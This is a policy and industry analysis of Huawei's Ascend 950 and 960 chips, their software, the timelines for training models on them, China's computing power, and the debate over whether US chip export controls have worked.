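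Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and Huawei first released CANN in 2018. Epoch considers CANN still years behind. For most new ideas in AI, someone has already written and tested a fast kernel for Nvidia's chips, while Ascend users often have to write their own. Epoch notes that the choice of inference software can change speed more than tenfold on identical hardware.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows how much immature software can slow training. The institute's engineers post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs, starting from a published open-source recipe that used only 11.67 percent of the chips' peak speed. After they rearranged the work and rewrote many kernels, utilisation rose to 34.22 percent. That nearly tripled the useful work from each chip, a bigger gain than the doubling in speed that Huawei promises from the 950DT to the 960DT.

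Much of the lost time came from communication between chips and from sparse attention, a technique that saves work by processing only selected parts of a long text. Communication accounted for 52 percent of the running time of all the operations on the chips. Sparse attention took up about a quarter of the remaining time, mostly because the chips had to gather scattered pieces of data while their arithmetic units sat nearly idle. Ordinary matrix multiplication, by contrast, kept its part of the chip more than 90 percent busy.

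The same project shows that a program can run on Ascend and still be very slow. One routine step took 2,307 microseconds with a kernel written in Triton, a general-purpose language for AI chips, and 309 microseconds after the engineers rewrote the kernel in Huawei's own language. The Triton version gave correct results, so a laboratory that checked only its program's results would not have noticed the problem.

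China Telecom dealt with these weaknesses by changing the model. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes the 910C as strong at matrix multiplication but more limited in memory bandwidth and in vector operations, the simpler calculations between multiplications. The engineers therefore gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so that each layer did more multiplication and there were fewer steps in between. This raised training speed by about 10 percent, and dividing the work among the chips differently added 16 percent.

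These projects show that skilled engineers can get good results from Ascend chips, but the engineers had to do work that Nvidia's customers can often skip. Some of that work, which was done for the 910C, will carry over to the 950 and 960, but engineers will have to retune many kernels for each new chip.

### What DeepSeek's libraries change

On 30 September 2026, two weeks after Huawei's announcement, DeepSeek published software components for Ascend. Huxiu describes two of them. TileKernels is a collection of kernels that developers can call from the same Python code on Nvidia and Ascend chips. DeepGEMM-Ascend does matrix multiplication and has the same interface as DeepSeek's existing library for Nvidia chips, so developers who know that library don't have to learn a new one.

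DeepSeek followed these with DeepInfer, the system that runs its commercial service. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) covered the first release on 20 October, and DeepSeek added the code it uses on Ascend in December. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) explains that most inference software had been tuned for CUDA for years, so Ascend users had to adapt it themselves. They can now start from code that already serves many users.

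The releases make it easier to try Ascend, but they don't let a company move a whole model from Nvidia automatically. Huxiu notes that developers still have to improve the model's speed and check that it runs reliably. The libraries also help less with training than with inference, because matrix multiplication was already the most efficient part of the Shenzhen project and DeepInfer doesn't help keep thousands of chips synchronized for months.

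The longer-term effect could be larger. Epoch describes a feedback loop that has helped Nvidia for years, in which leading laboratories push its chips to their limits and Nvidia uses what they find to improve its software and next designs. DeepSeek has been part of that loop. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), the investor Kai-Fu Lee said in a podcast that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to consult its young engineers, who suggested changes to the design of Nvidia's chips.

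Epoch thinks Huawei could build a similar loop, because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and often publish their work. But the 960DT is due within months, so Huawei has presumably finished designing it. Huawei can use lessons from DeepSeek's service in late 2026 to improve the chip's software, but will probably have to wait for a later chip to improve the hardware.

### From a ready chip to a finished model

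Huawei's date for the 960DT covers only the first of several steps towards a new AI model. The second step is supply in volume, and the previous generation is the best guide to its timing. The 950PR was still scarce in September, two quarters after its due date. Xu expected volume supply of 950DT supernodes at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, up to about a quarter after the 950DT chip's due date.

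Huawei's statement that 950 supernodes were already in commercial use is now easier to reconcile with this than it was in September. Huawei's cloud division planned to start renting out clusters of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek measured its December figures on 950DT machines, so at least some 950DTs were serving customers by then. Huawei seems to have supplied its own cloud and a few important customers first, while most buyers wait for larger volumes. If it does the same with the 960DT, the first reports of commercial use will be weak evidence of how many chips exist.

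The table gives a fast and a slow schedule for a large model trained on the 960DT. Huawei has announced only the chip's date, and the other dates are estimates.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ready | January 2027 | March 2027 | Huawei's roadmap |
| Supply in volume | April 2027 | October 2027 | the delays for the 950DT and 950PR |
| Cluster built and tested | July 2027 | February 2028 | reports that the Atlas 960E supernode is due in Q3 or Q4 2027 |
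| Pretraining finished | September 2027 | July 2028 | about 50 days with well-tuned software, 145 with poor software |
| Model released | December 2027 | October 2028 | two to three months of post-training and testing |

The fast schedule leaves no room for a failed run or a late part. Experience with earlier chips suggests a timeline closer to the slow schedule. Reuters reported in April 2025 that mass shipments of the 910C would start as early as the next month, and China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview about 19 months later. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, and Meta released Llama 3 about a year and a half later. Neither China Telecom nor Meta rushed to be first to use a new chip, so a determined laboratory could be quicker.

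The pretraining times in the table come from a common rule of thumb:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A full Atlas 960E with 4,096 chips would take 48 days, running in FP8 at the 35 percent utilisation Huawei advertises for large clusters. It would take 145 days at the 11.67 percent the Shenzhen engineers started with.

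A single supernode could therefore train a respectable model, but the largest American models need far more computation. Epoch has estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 40 times as many. Finishing that run in 48 days would take about 170,000 Ascend 960DTs. All the Chinese HBM that Epoch allots to Huawei's 950DTs in 2026 would be enough for only about 80,000. Huawei should have more HBM in 2027, but it will need some of that for 950DTs.

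The 950DT is therefore more likely than the 960DT to affect training in 2027. If DeepSeek received all 160,000 of the 950DTs it wants, linked them into one cluster and reached 35 percent utilisation, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. But DeepSeek plans to use them for inference, and no one has shown that Ascend chips can train reliably at that scale. Still, the 950DT will reach customers first, and it depends on much the same software as the 960DT.

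### How far is China behind?

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, although China's stock of computing power is many times smaller than America's. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Such comparisons cover only models that the public can test, so they miss any stronger ones that laboratories keep private.

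This gap is weak evidence about Ascend, because leading Chinese laboratories have trained mostly on Nvidia chips, including ones they rented abroad. It also doesn't translate directly into a gap in computing power, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less. An earlier Epoch study estimated that the computing power required halves about every eight months, so a laboratory that copies a result seven months later needs only a little more than half as much. Chinese laboratories can also learn from published research and avoid some of the leaders' failed experiments.

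Chi and Xu give a Chinese figure of 2,592 EFLOPS for total computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. They don't name the number format, but Chinese official statistics usually count 16-bit operations. China would then have about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or half as many if the figure counts FP8 operations. The total presumably includes Nvidia chips in China but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

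The American government publishes no equivalent total, but Nvidia's output gives a rough idea of the gap. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If American companies buy only half of them, they will add more than four times China's entire stock of computing power in one year. China's stock grew by about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the year to September, which is fast, but the absolute gap is almost certainly still widening.

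The 960DT can't quickly change this. Each chip has about the same FP8 speed as an H100, so 80,000 of them would add about 3 percent to China's total, and less if Huawei made fewer 950DTs to save memory for the 960DT.

### How weaker chips could matter sooner

The Ascend 960 could affect the AI race before anyone trains a large model on it, because each one used to answer users' questions can free an Nvidia chip for research or training. The gain depends on which Nvidia chip is freed. An H800 or H200 is useful for training, but an H20 performs far fewer calculations per second, so freeing one would help a laboratory much less.

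Inference is also becoming part of training. Laboratories now improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. An AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) can generate a lot of text in each attempt. China Telecom uses one group of chips to generate the attempts and another to update the model, according to *TeleChat to Xing4*. A laboratory could in principle generate attempts on Ascends and keep its Nvidia chips for updating the model, but it would have to ensure that both kinds of chip gave nearly the same results.

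Agents also suit the 960DT because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. Much of that input is already in the cache, so the chip spends more time reading stored data and generating text than processing new input. This work depends more on memory, where the 960DT is close to Nvidia's B300, than on arithmetic, where it is far behind. DeepSeek's average of 98,000 input tokens per request suggests that agents may already produce much of its traffic.

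Better methods can also make up for weaker chips. MiniMax redesigned M4 with a form of sparse attention that uses only about 0.2 percent of the data in its calculations, and it supplemented the chips' scarce memory with solid-state drives. Yan said this made the model 55 times as efficient overall as it had been two months earlier. That is the company's own figure, and the gain is probably largest for very long inputs. Yan still blamed M4's shortcomings on a lack of computing power. American companies can adopt similar methods, and because they have more chips, they can do more with the same efficiency gain.

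Electricity costs little compared with what inference can earn, so the poor energy efficiency of Huawei's chips matters less there. If an Ascend card and its cooling used 2 kilowatts and electricity cost half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 1 yuan an hour, less than 1 percent of the 118 yuan that DeepSeek reportedly earns from a card in that time. China can also build power plants and grid connections quickly, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces, including Inner Mongolia, were halving electricity bills for data centres with Chinese chips. Huawei's customers can therefore afford to run inefficient chips if they can get them, but cheap electricity doesn't ease the memory shortage.

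These arguments apply most to the race for the widest use, and mainly inside China. If Huawei delivers the 960DT in quantity during 2027, Chinese companies could serve more users and run more agents within months, without waiting for a new model trained on it. Abroad, Huawei has begun renting out clusters of Ascend 950 chips and is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, but it has too few chips for a full expansion. Chinese models can spread there without Ascend chips, because many of their developers let anyone download and run them. DeepInfer, for example, also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies in most other countries can buy.

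## Does the roadmap show that US chip controls have failed?

The roadmap doesn't show that the controls have failed. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines still make Huawei's chips slower and scarcer than they would otherwise be. The limits on Nvidia's sales have kept a lot of computing power from Chinese laboratories, but they have also helped Huawei win customers and software developers.

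### What the controls were meant to do

American officials have given the controls at least four aims, and the roadmap can be evidence that the controls failed at one aim and succeeded at another.

The Commerce Department gave a military reason for the October 2022 rules, and supporters of tighter controls still cite it. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* summarises their view that limiting China's access to advanced computing is prudent, even at a high economic cost, because the technology could shape future military balances.

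In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a broader aim. The United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but he said it now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. President Trump has also stressed the importance of leading, and ABC News quoted him in September 2026 as saying that "whoever wins in AI, wins".

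Slowing China's AI is a separate aim, since the United States could also keep its lead by moving faster. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), combines both approaches in one strategy, in which controls restrict China's computing power while American industrial policy and foreign partnerships widen the gap. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, inferred a similar aim from a January 2025 rule on chip sales worldwide. The rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew, was meant to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and countries it trusted.

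The fourth aim, keeping China dependent on American technology, is a reason to sell it chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, described a shift in the administration's theory of competition with China. It noted that only a few months earlier, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the sales "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick.

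| Aim | What would count as failure | What the roadmap adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military use | China's armed forces get the computing power they need | Almost nothing, since the military could take priority for a small number of chips |
| Slow China's AI | Chinese laboratories have as much computing power as they would have had without controls | Little, since Huawei gave no production figures |
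| Keep a lead | The gap in chips, total computing power or models closes | Some evidence on chips, none on the other two |
| Preserve dependence | Chinese customers and developers leave Nvidia for good | The most, since a new chip each year gives them a reason to commit to Huawei |

### The case that the controls backfired

Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China's data centres were helping rivals gain customers and developers, as Huxiu noted. Gaining customers and developers can help Huawei even while its chips are worse than Nvidia's.

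A Chinese company planning a data centre several years ahead can't count on an American export licence, so it has a reason to spend time and money on a domestic chip. According to a November 2023 Reuters report, the Chinese search company Baidu ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips as early as that August, when the industry expected Washington to tighten its rules on Nvidia's chips.

These customers also add to Huawei's chip revenue, which China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026), a summary of a Fox News report, expected to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, enough demand lets companies cut costs, fund research and justify larger factories. Rhodium says China's protected home market gives it this advantage, and that no single Western market can match it. But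 Huawei has far less to spend than Nvidia, whose data-centre business took in $12 billion about every ten days in the quarter to October 2026.

Huawei's gain in developers may be the hardest to reverse. Epoch AI thinks the controls have held Huawei back, but agrees that they also push more work onto Ascend chips, which helps Huawei find and fix weaknesses in its software. A laboratory that has already tuned its programs for Ascend has less to gain from returning to Nvidia.

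Jensen Huang argued for years as Nvidia's chief executive that the controls were backfiring, before Nvidia announced his resignation in November 2026. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. He has also called Huawei "the single most formidable technology company in China". Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but independent estimates of market share support his claim that Nvidia was losing China to local rivals.

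Some critics with no commercial interest in chip sales agree with Huang. Imran Khalid argued in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), published by the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus, that Washington's chip restrictions were not working as their designers had imagined. Khalid cited an analysis in the journal *American Affairs*, which found that China's makers of chipmaking equipment had advanced further than seemed plausible a few years earlier. According to the same analysis, Huawei was building factories in Shenzhen to make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale, possibly in 2026. This is good evidence that China is replacing foreign suppliers, but not that it has caught up with them, since TSMC was already mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

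The investment strategist Klement (2026) makes a similar case in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, using a European Commission study. American chip exports to China have fallen by 22 to 36 percent since 2020, but other countries have filled much of the gap. China's share of the global semiconductor industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. Klement adds that within a year of the 2022 controls, Huawei was selling a phone with the kind of chip the controls were supposed to prevent.

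Klement's figures cover the whole semiconductor industry, which mostly makes chips for cars, appliances and other products that the AI controls don't target. They also end before the December 2024 controls on memory, which now limit Ascend production the most. The phone is better evidence, because it showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips in volume without EUV machines. But SMIC has much more trouble making the larger dies in AI chips.

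American companies also complain about lost business. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, surveyed 31 of its members in July 2026. According to 凤凰网, 73 percent said they had lost orders to Chinese competitors because of export licensing delays, and more than 80 percent said Chinese or other foreign suppliers already offered similar products. The council represents more than 270 companies that want to sell to China, and members with complaints were probably the most likely to answer. The survey also covered energy, health care and industrial goods, so it mainly shows that the licensing system is slow. It is poor evidence about AI chips, because the alternatives to Nvidia's products are much weaker.

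### The case that the controls work

According to Epoch, the controls caused much of Huawei's lag in both the number and speed of its chips. It concludes that they have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" but have not stopped it.

Huawei's history supports this. In August 2019 it launched the Ascend 910, which TSMC made. Huawei gave the chip's peak speed as 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about twice that of the V100, Nvidia's best data-centre chip at the time. Nvidia moved ahead in 2020 with the A100, at 312 trillion, but the two companies were still close. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The 960DT is due to reach the H100's speed more than four years after Nvidia did.

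This comparison makes the old Ascend look better than it was, because the chip had immature software and few outside users. It is also mostly evidence that the 2019 and 2020 controls on Huawei worked, since the October 2022 rules came after Huawei had lost TSMC as its manufacturer. Still, it is hard to explain how Huawei fell so far behind without that loss.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the most direct case among policy analysts that the controls have worked. He argued in 2026 that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, "thanks in significant part to U.S. and allied export controls". He estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Feith wrote this before Huawei announced its new dates. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's best chips will be about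 nine times as powerful as Huawei's in early 2027, measured at the FP4 format, so the roadmap weakens this part of his argument.

Chinese developers also say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. MiniMax's founder made much the same complaint in December 2026, and neither founder had an obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

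But the controls have held back Chinese models less than Chinese chips. The models are only months behind the best American ones, while the chips are years behind. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that better techniques can make up for limited computing power. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes a similar point about DeepSeek's R1 model, which came close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning in January 2025.

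DeepSeek built R1 on V3, the model it had trained on Nvidia's H800s. R1 therefore depended heavily on a gap in the first export rules as well as on better techniques. Even so, the controls look less successful when judged by their effect on the best models than when judged by chip counts.

### What a roadmap and a company's output can measure

The roadmap mainly shows what Huawei's designers expect to finish. The controls restrict manufacturing more than design, and the roadmap gives no production figures, so Huawei could meet every date while making few chips. Huawei's record is also mixed, since the 950PR came out on schedule but the supernode for that generation was much smaller than promised.

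Customers' purchases and the contents of the finished chip will be much better evidence than the roadmap. The Information reported that the 960DT would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If a teardown finds Korean memory, the chip's early arrival will show that the memory controls leak. If the memory comes from CXMT, the chip will show that China can replace what the United States has restricted. Either result could count against the controls. Leakage is a failure of enforcement, but better enforcement would do little about a working Chinese substitute.

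Epoch finds that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This is a fair test of Huawei's manufacturing but a poorer measure of how much computing power China has. Epoch calls Huawei a useful proxy for China's progress in making its own AI chips but notes that other Chinese designers are emerging. Deng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, that Huawei and Cambricon were both set to take a much larger share of the Chinese market.

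Adding the other Chinese companies doesn't change the result much. Epoch puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing production at about 80 percent. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, China as a whole would make about 1.1 million, or roughly 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia is an imperfect stand-in for the United States, because it sells worldwide and because other American companies, such as Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips.

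A bigger problem with this yardstick is that Chinese laboratories use chips that no Chinese company made. In December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented and smuggled chips. Their report, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), models two American policies:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
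|---|---|---|---|
| More permissive, with Chinese companies renting chips from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, with tight limits on rental and smuggling and no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Even under the strict policy, the gap Rhodium projects for 2027 is less than half Nvidia's 26-fold lead over Huawei in annual production. The production figure covers one year's output, while Rhodium's covers all the chips in use and is more useful for judging what Chinese laboratories can do.

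### How much the controls leaked

Wessner (2026), an innovation policy specialist at CSIS, published *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* four days after Huawei's announcement. Wessner argued that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, so the United States also has to keep investing in its own technology. Gina Raimondo, who issued the 2022 rules as Biden's commerce secretary, had come to a similar view by December 2024, when she told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that the United States had to innovate faster.

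How long the delay lasts depends partly on enforcement, which has often been slow. Governments typically discussed new limits for months before applying them, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Huawei stockpiled Korean memory, and Chinese chipmakers stockpiled lithography machines. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024, just after the Dutch government tightened its limits.

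The American Action Forum says that enforcers also can't effectively track AI chips at scale, and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. Huawei obtained TSMC wafers through one such intermediary, Sophgo, in 2024.

In a more recent case described by Rhodium, American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports Rhodium cites, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control bureau, and a plan to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations in November 2026. The same month, it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting American chips in data centres abroad.

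Rhodium's 2027 figures give a rough idea of how much these routes matter. If the American total is about the same under both policies, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with only 58 percent of the computing power they would otherwise have. The other 42 percent would come from rented, smuggled and licensed American chips. Strict enforcement would therefore affect China's computing power in 2027 more than the 960DT is likely to.

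People who agree on the length of the delay can still disagree about its value. Rhodium says the main point of dispute is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Some people, including many at Anthropic, an American AI company, think that whoever first automates it could gain a decisive lead. If they are right, even a delay of a year or two now could matter enormously. Huang and others expect AI to keep developing gradually, so they give more weight to the sales and influence the United States loses because of the controls. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from ICLE, an American law and economics institute, also attributes the dispute over the controls to different predictions about timing.

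### What China would have built without the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US chip controls of October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. A year later, its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of making 70 percent of basic core components and key materials at home by 2025. Huawei unveiled the Ascend series in October 2018, seven months before the United States put the company on the Entity List. The controls didn't create Huawei's ambition to make AI chips, and Beijing would probably have kept funding them without the controls.

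Before the controls, Chinese laboratories mostly chose Nvidia's chips. Government plans had not persuaded them to accept weaker Chinese chips and unfamiliar software, but the threat of losing access to Nvidia's chips gave them a much better reason to try. The controls therefore probably sped up the adoption of Ascend chips, though it is hard to say by how much.

Without any controls, Huawei would have better chips to sell. It could use TSMC's newest processes and buy memory from SK Hynix, as AMD does. AMD's MI355X, released in 2025, has as much memory as Nvidia's B300 and three-quarters of its FP4 compute. It does about 10 PFLOPS, while Huawei's 950DT does 2. Huawei was a strong chip designer when it lost access to TSMC, so it could plausibly have produced something similar to the MI355X.

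Chinese laboratories would also have far more Nvidia chips. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had recently brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers took 20 percent of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026, they would get:

23 million H100-equivalents × 0.20 = 4.6 million H100-equivalents

That is more than five times Huawei's expected output for the year. Chinese buyers could get less, because Nvidia can't meet demand and other customers would compete for its chips. But even half that amount would be far more than Huawei could replace with its expected output.

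Washington could also have kept the controls on memory and chipmaking machines while letting Nvidia sell freely. Huawei would then have lacked both good parts and customers. This would have served the aim of keeping China dependent, but it would have given Chinese laboratories far more computing power. The Cipher Brief notes a related criticism of licensed sales, that American companies might help pay for the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

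For now, the extra customers mainly raise prices, because Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers. The higher profits could matter more in a few years, if they persuade CXMT, SMIC and their suppliers to build more factories. The argument that the controls backfire is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for 2027.

Huawei is also putting more effort into techniques that the controls leave open. It plans to stack chips in layers with LogicFolding, and the United States doesn't restrict most of the machines that bond the layers together, according to Epoch's survey of stacking equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Besi also sells other machines, so this is only a rough sign of interest in stacking. Epoch doesn't expect stacking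 to provide any help for Ascend chips until 2030.

Rhodium's scenarios also provide a test of the backfire argument. Suppose strict controls made Chinese chip production grow quickly, and it would have grown slowly under the permissive policy. Rhodium's estimates imply that the American lead in computing power in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would have given the United States a larger lead in 2027, and even a strong backfire would only cancel out that benefit by 2030. Critics of strict controls can still point to lost sales and influence, but these estimates give little support to their case on computing power.

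China's own restrictions make it harder to tell what American policy caused. China has blocked many of the H20 and H200 chips that the United States licensed, so lifting the American limits now might not bring Nvidia's customers back. But China's distrust of American suppliers is partly a response to American policy. In 2018 the United States temporarily cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, from American parts and nearly put it out of business. The restrictions on Huawei followed a year later. After that, even favorable licensing terms would have looked risky to Chinese officials.

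Beijing might also have accepted better chips. It rejected Nvidia products that Washington had approved partly because they were old or slow. Nobody knows whether it would also reject Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips, which have no Chinese equivalent.

Keeping China dependent on Nvidia may also be harder than Lutnick suggested, because it relies largely on developers' attachment to CUDA. Zhou (2026) reported in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* that Huawei's Guo Ping expects rapid changes in AI to weaken advantages such as CUDA. Guo was encouraging new employees, so his optimism is unsurprising. But if he is right, selling China more Nvidia chips would create less lasting dependence than it once did.

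### Is America losing markets outside China?

Critics of the controls also warn that Huawei could use its strength at home to take customers from Nvidia abroad. The Straits Times says Huawei is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, from chips to software, and is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt.

Interest has not always led to orders. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but the ministry withdrew the statement the next day. Buyers also have to consider the Commerce Department's warning that using Ascend 910-series chips could break American law.

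Huawei began renting out its newer Ascend 950 chips to cloud customers outside China on 30 November 2026, as planned, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), in the Swiss trade magazine IT Reseller, described demand as remarkable and attributed it to geopolitics and customers' wish for more than one supplier. Some buyers may therefore want Huawei's chips even if they can get Nvidia's.

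The service still seems small. Each of its clusters has slightly less FP8 computing power than a single rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Huawei has not announced how many clusters it will offer to foreign customers.

In November, a data centre opened in a southern coastal city in China to serve foreign customers with Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei built it with several other Chinese companies. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) put the cost at 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Huawei is asking more than 250,000 yuan a card, so that would buy fewer than 4,000 cards even if all of it went on cards, while DeepSeek alone wants 160,000. Four thousand of these cards have about as much computing power as 2,000 H100s, less than half of what the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was reportedly renting from an Nvidia-equipped data centre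 in Jakarta.

Huawei put off a full expansion abroad because of the chip shortage at home. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, took the delay as a reprieve for Nvidia and AMD. Huawei can still use its new cloud service to win foreign customers, since renting out a few clusters would let it keep nearly all its chips in China.

Nvidia shows little sign so far of losing sales outside China. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, while it sold almost no AI chips to China. The controls on memory and machines are a large part of why Huawei has so few chips to export, which also protects Nvidia's foreign markets for now.

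This could change if Chinese memory production grows or Washington makes Nvidia's chips harder to buy in other countries. The November rule added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where officials saw a high risk that chips would be diverted to China. Companies there may have to wait longer for Nvidia's chips, which would give them more reason to consider buying from Huawei once it has enough chips to sell.

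## What policies do commentators draw from the roadmap?

Commentators use Huawei's progress to argue for four policies: selling China better American chips, tightening the controls on memory and chipmaking machines, enforcing existing rules more strictly, and discouraging other countries from using Ascend. Most supporters already held these views before September 2026. The US government has moved furthest on enforcement, and it did so after a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching Chinese companies through Southeast Asia, not because of the roadmap.

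### US policy in December 2026

Huawei announced its new dates a week before Xi Jinping visited Washington. George Chen of The Asia Group thought the timing showed Beijing's confidence in its technology, according to ABC News. The summit on 24 September produced no agreement on chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the next day that the trade talks had not covered the advanced American chips that need licences. He called these chips "the crown jewels of American technology", according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026).

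CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also extended their trade truce, due to expire in November, until 10 January 2027. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions they left unresolved.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, set the limits on selling chips directly to China in a January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It reviews licence applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second.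 The B300 exceeds both limits.

In November the bureau issued a rule on renting chips abroad. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump and Xi agreed to use for AI.) The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

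- **Renting.** Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or three racks of B300s.
- **Existing data centres.** Those already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.
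- **Extra countries.** Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for buyers that have an American parent.
- **Chip factories.** Manufacturers and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

The Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly rented in Jakarta have a combined score more than six times the threshold. But the bureau controls the export and transfer of chips, not rental services, so the rule does not seem to cover chips that stay in American data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

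Congress has considered going further. The table lists the main bills and some of the steps they have gone through.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control the renting of chips as well as their export | The House passed it in January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with major arms sales | A House committee approved it in January 2026 |
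| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones | The Senate passed it in a defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location | Members introduced it in both chambers in May 2025 |
| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match American limits on chipmaking machines | Members introduced it in April 2026 |

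Nvidia still described the Remote Access Security Act as a bill in August 2026. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Selling China better chips

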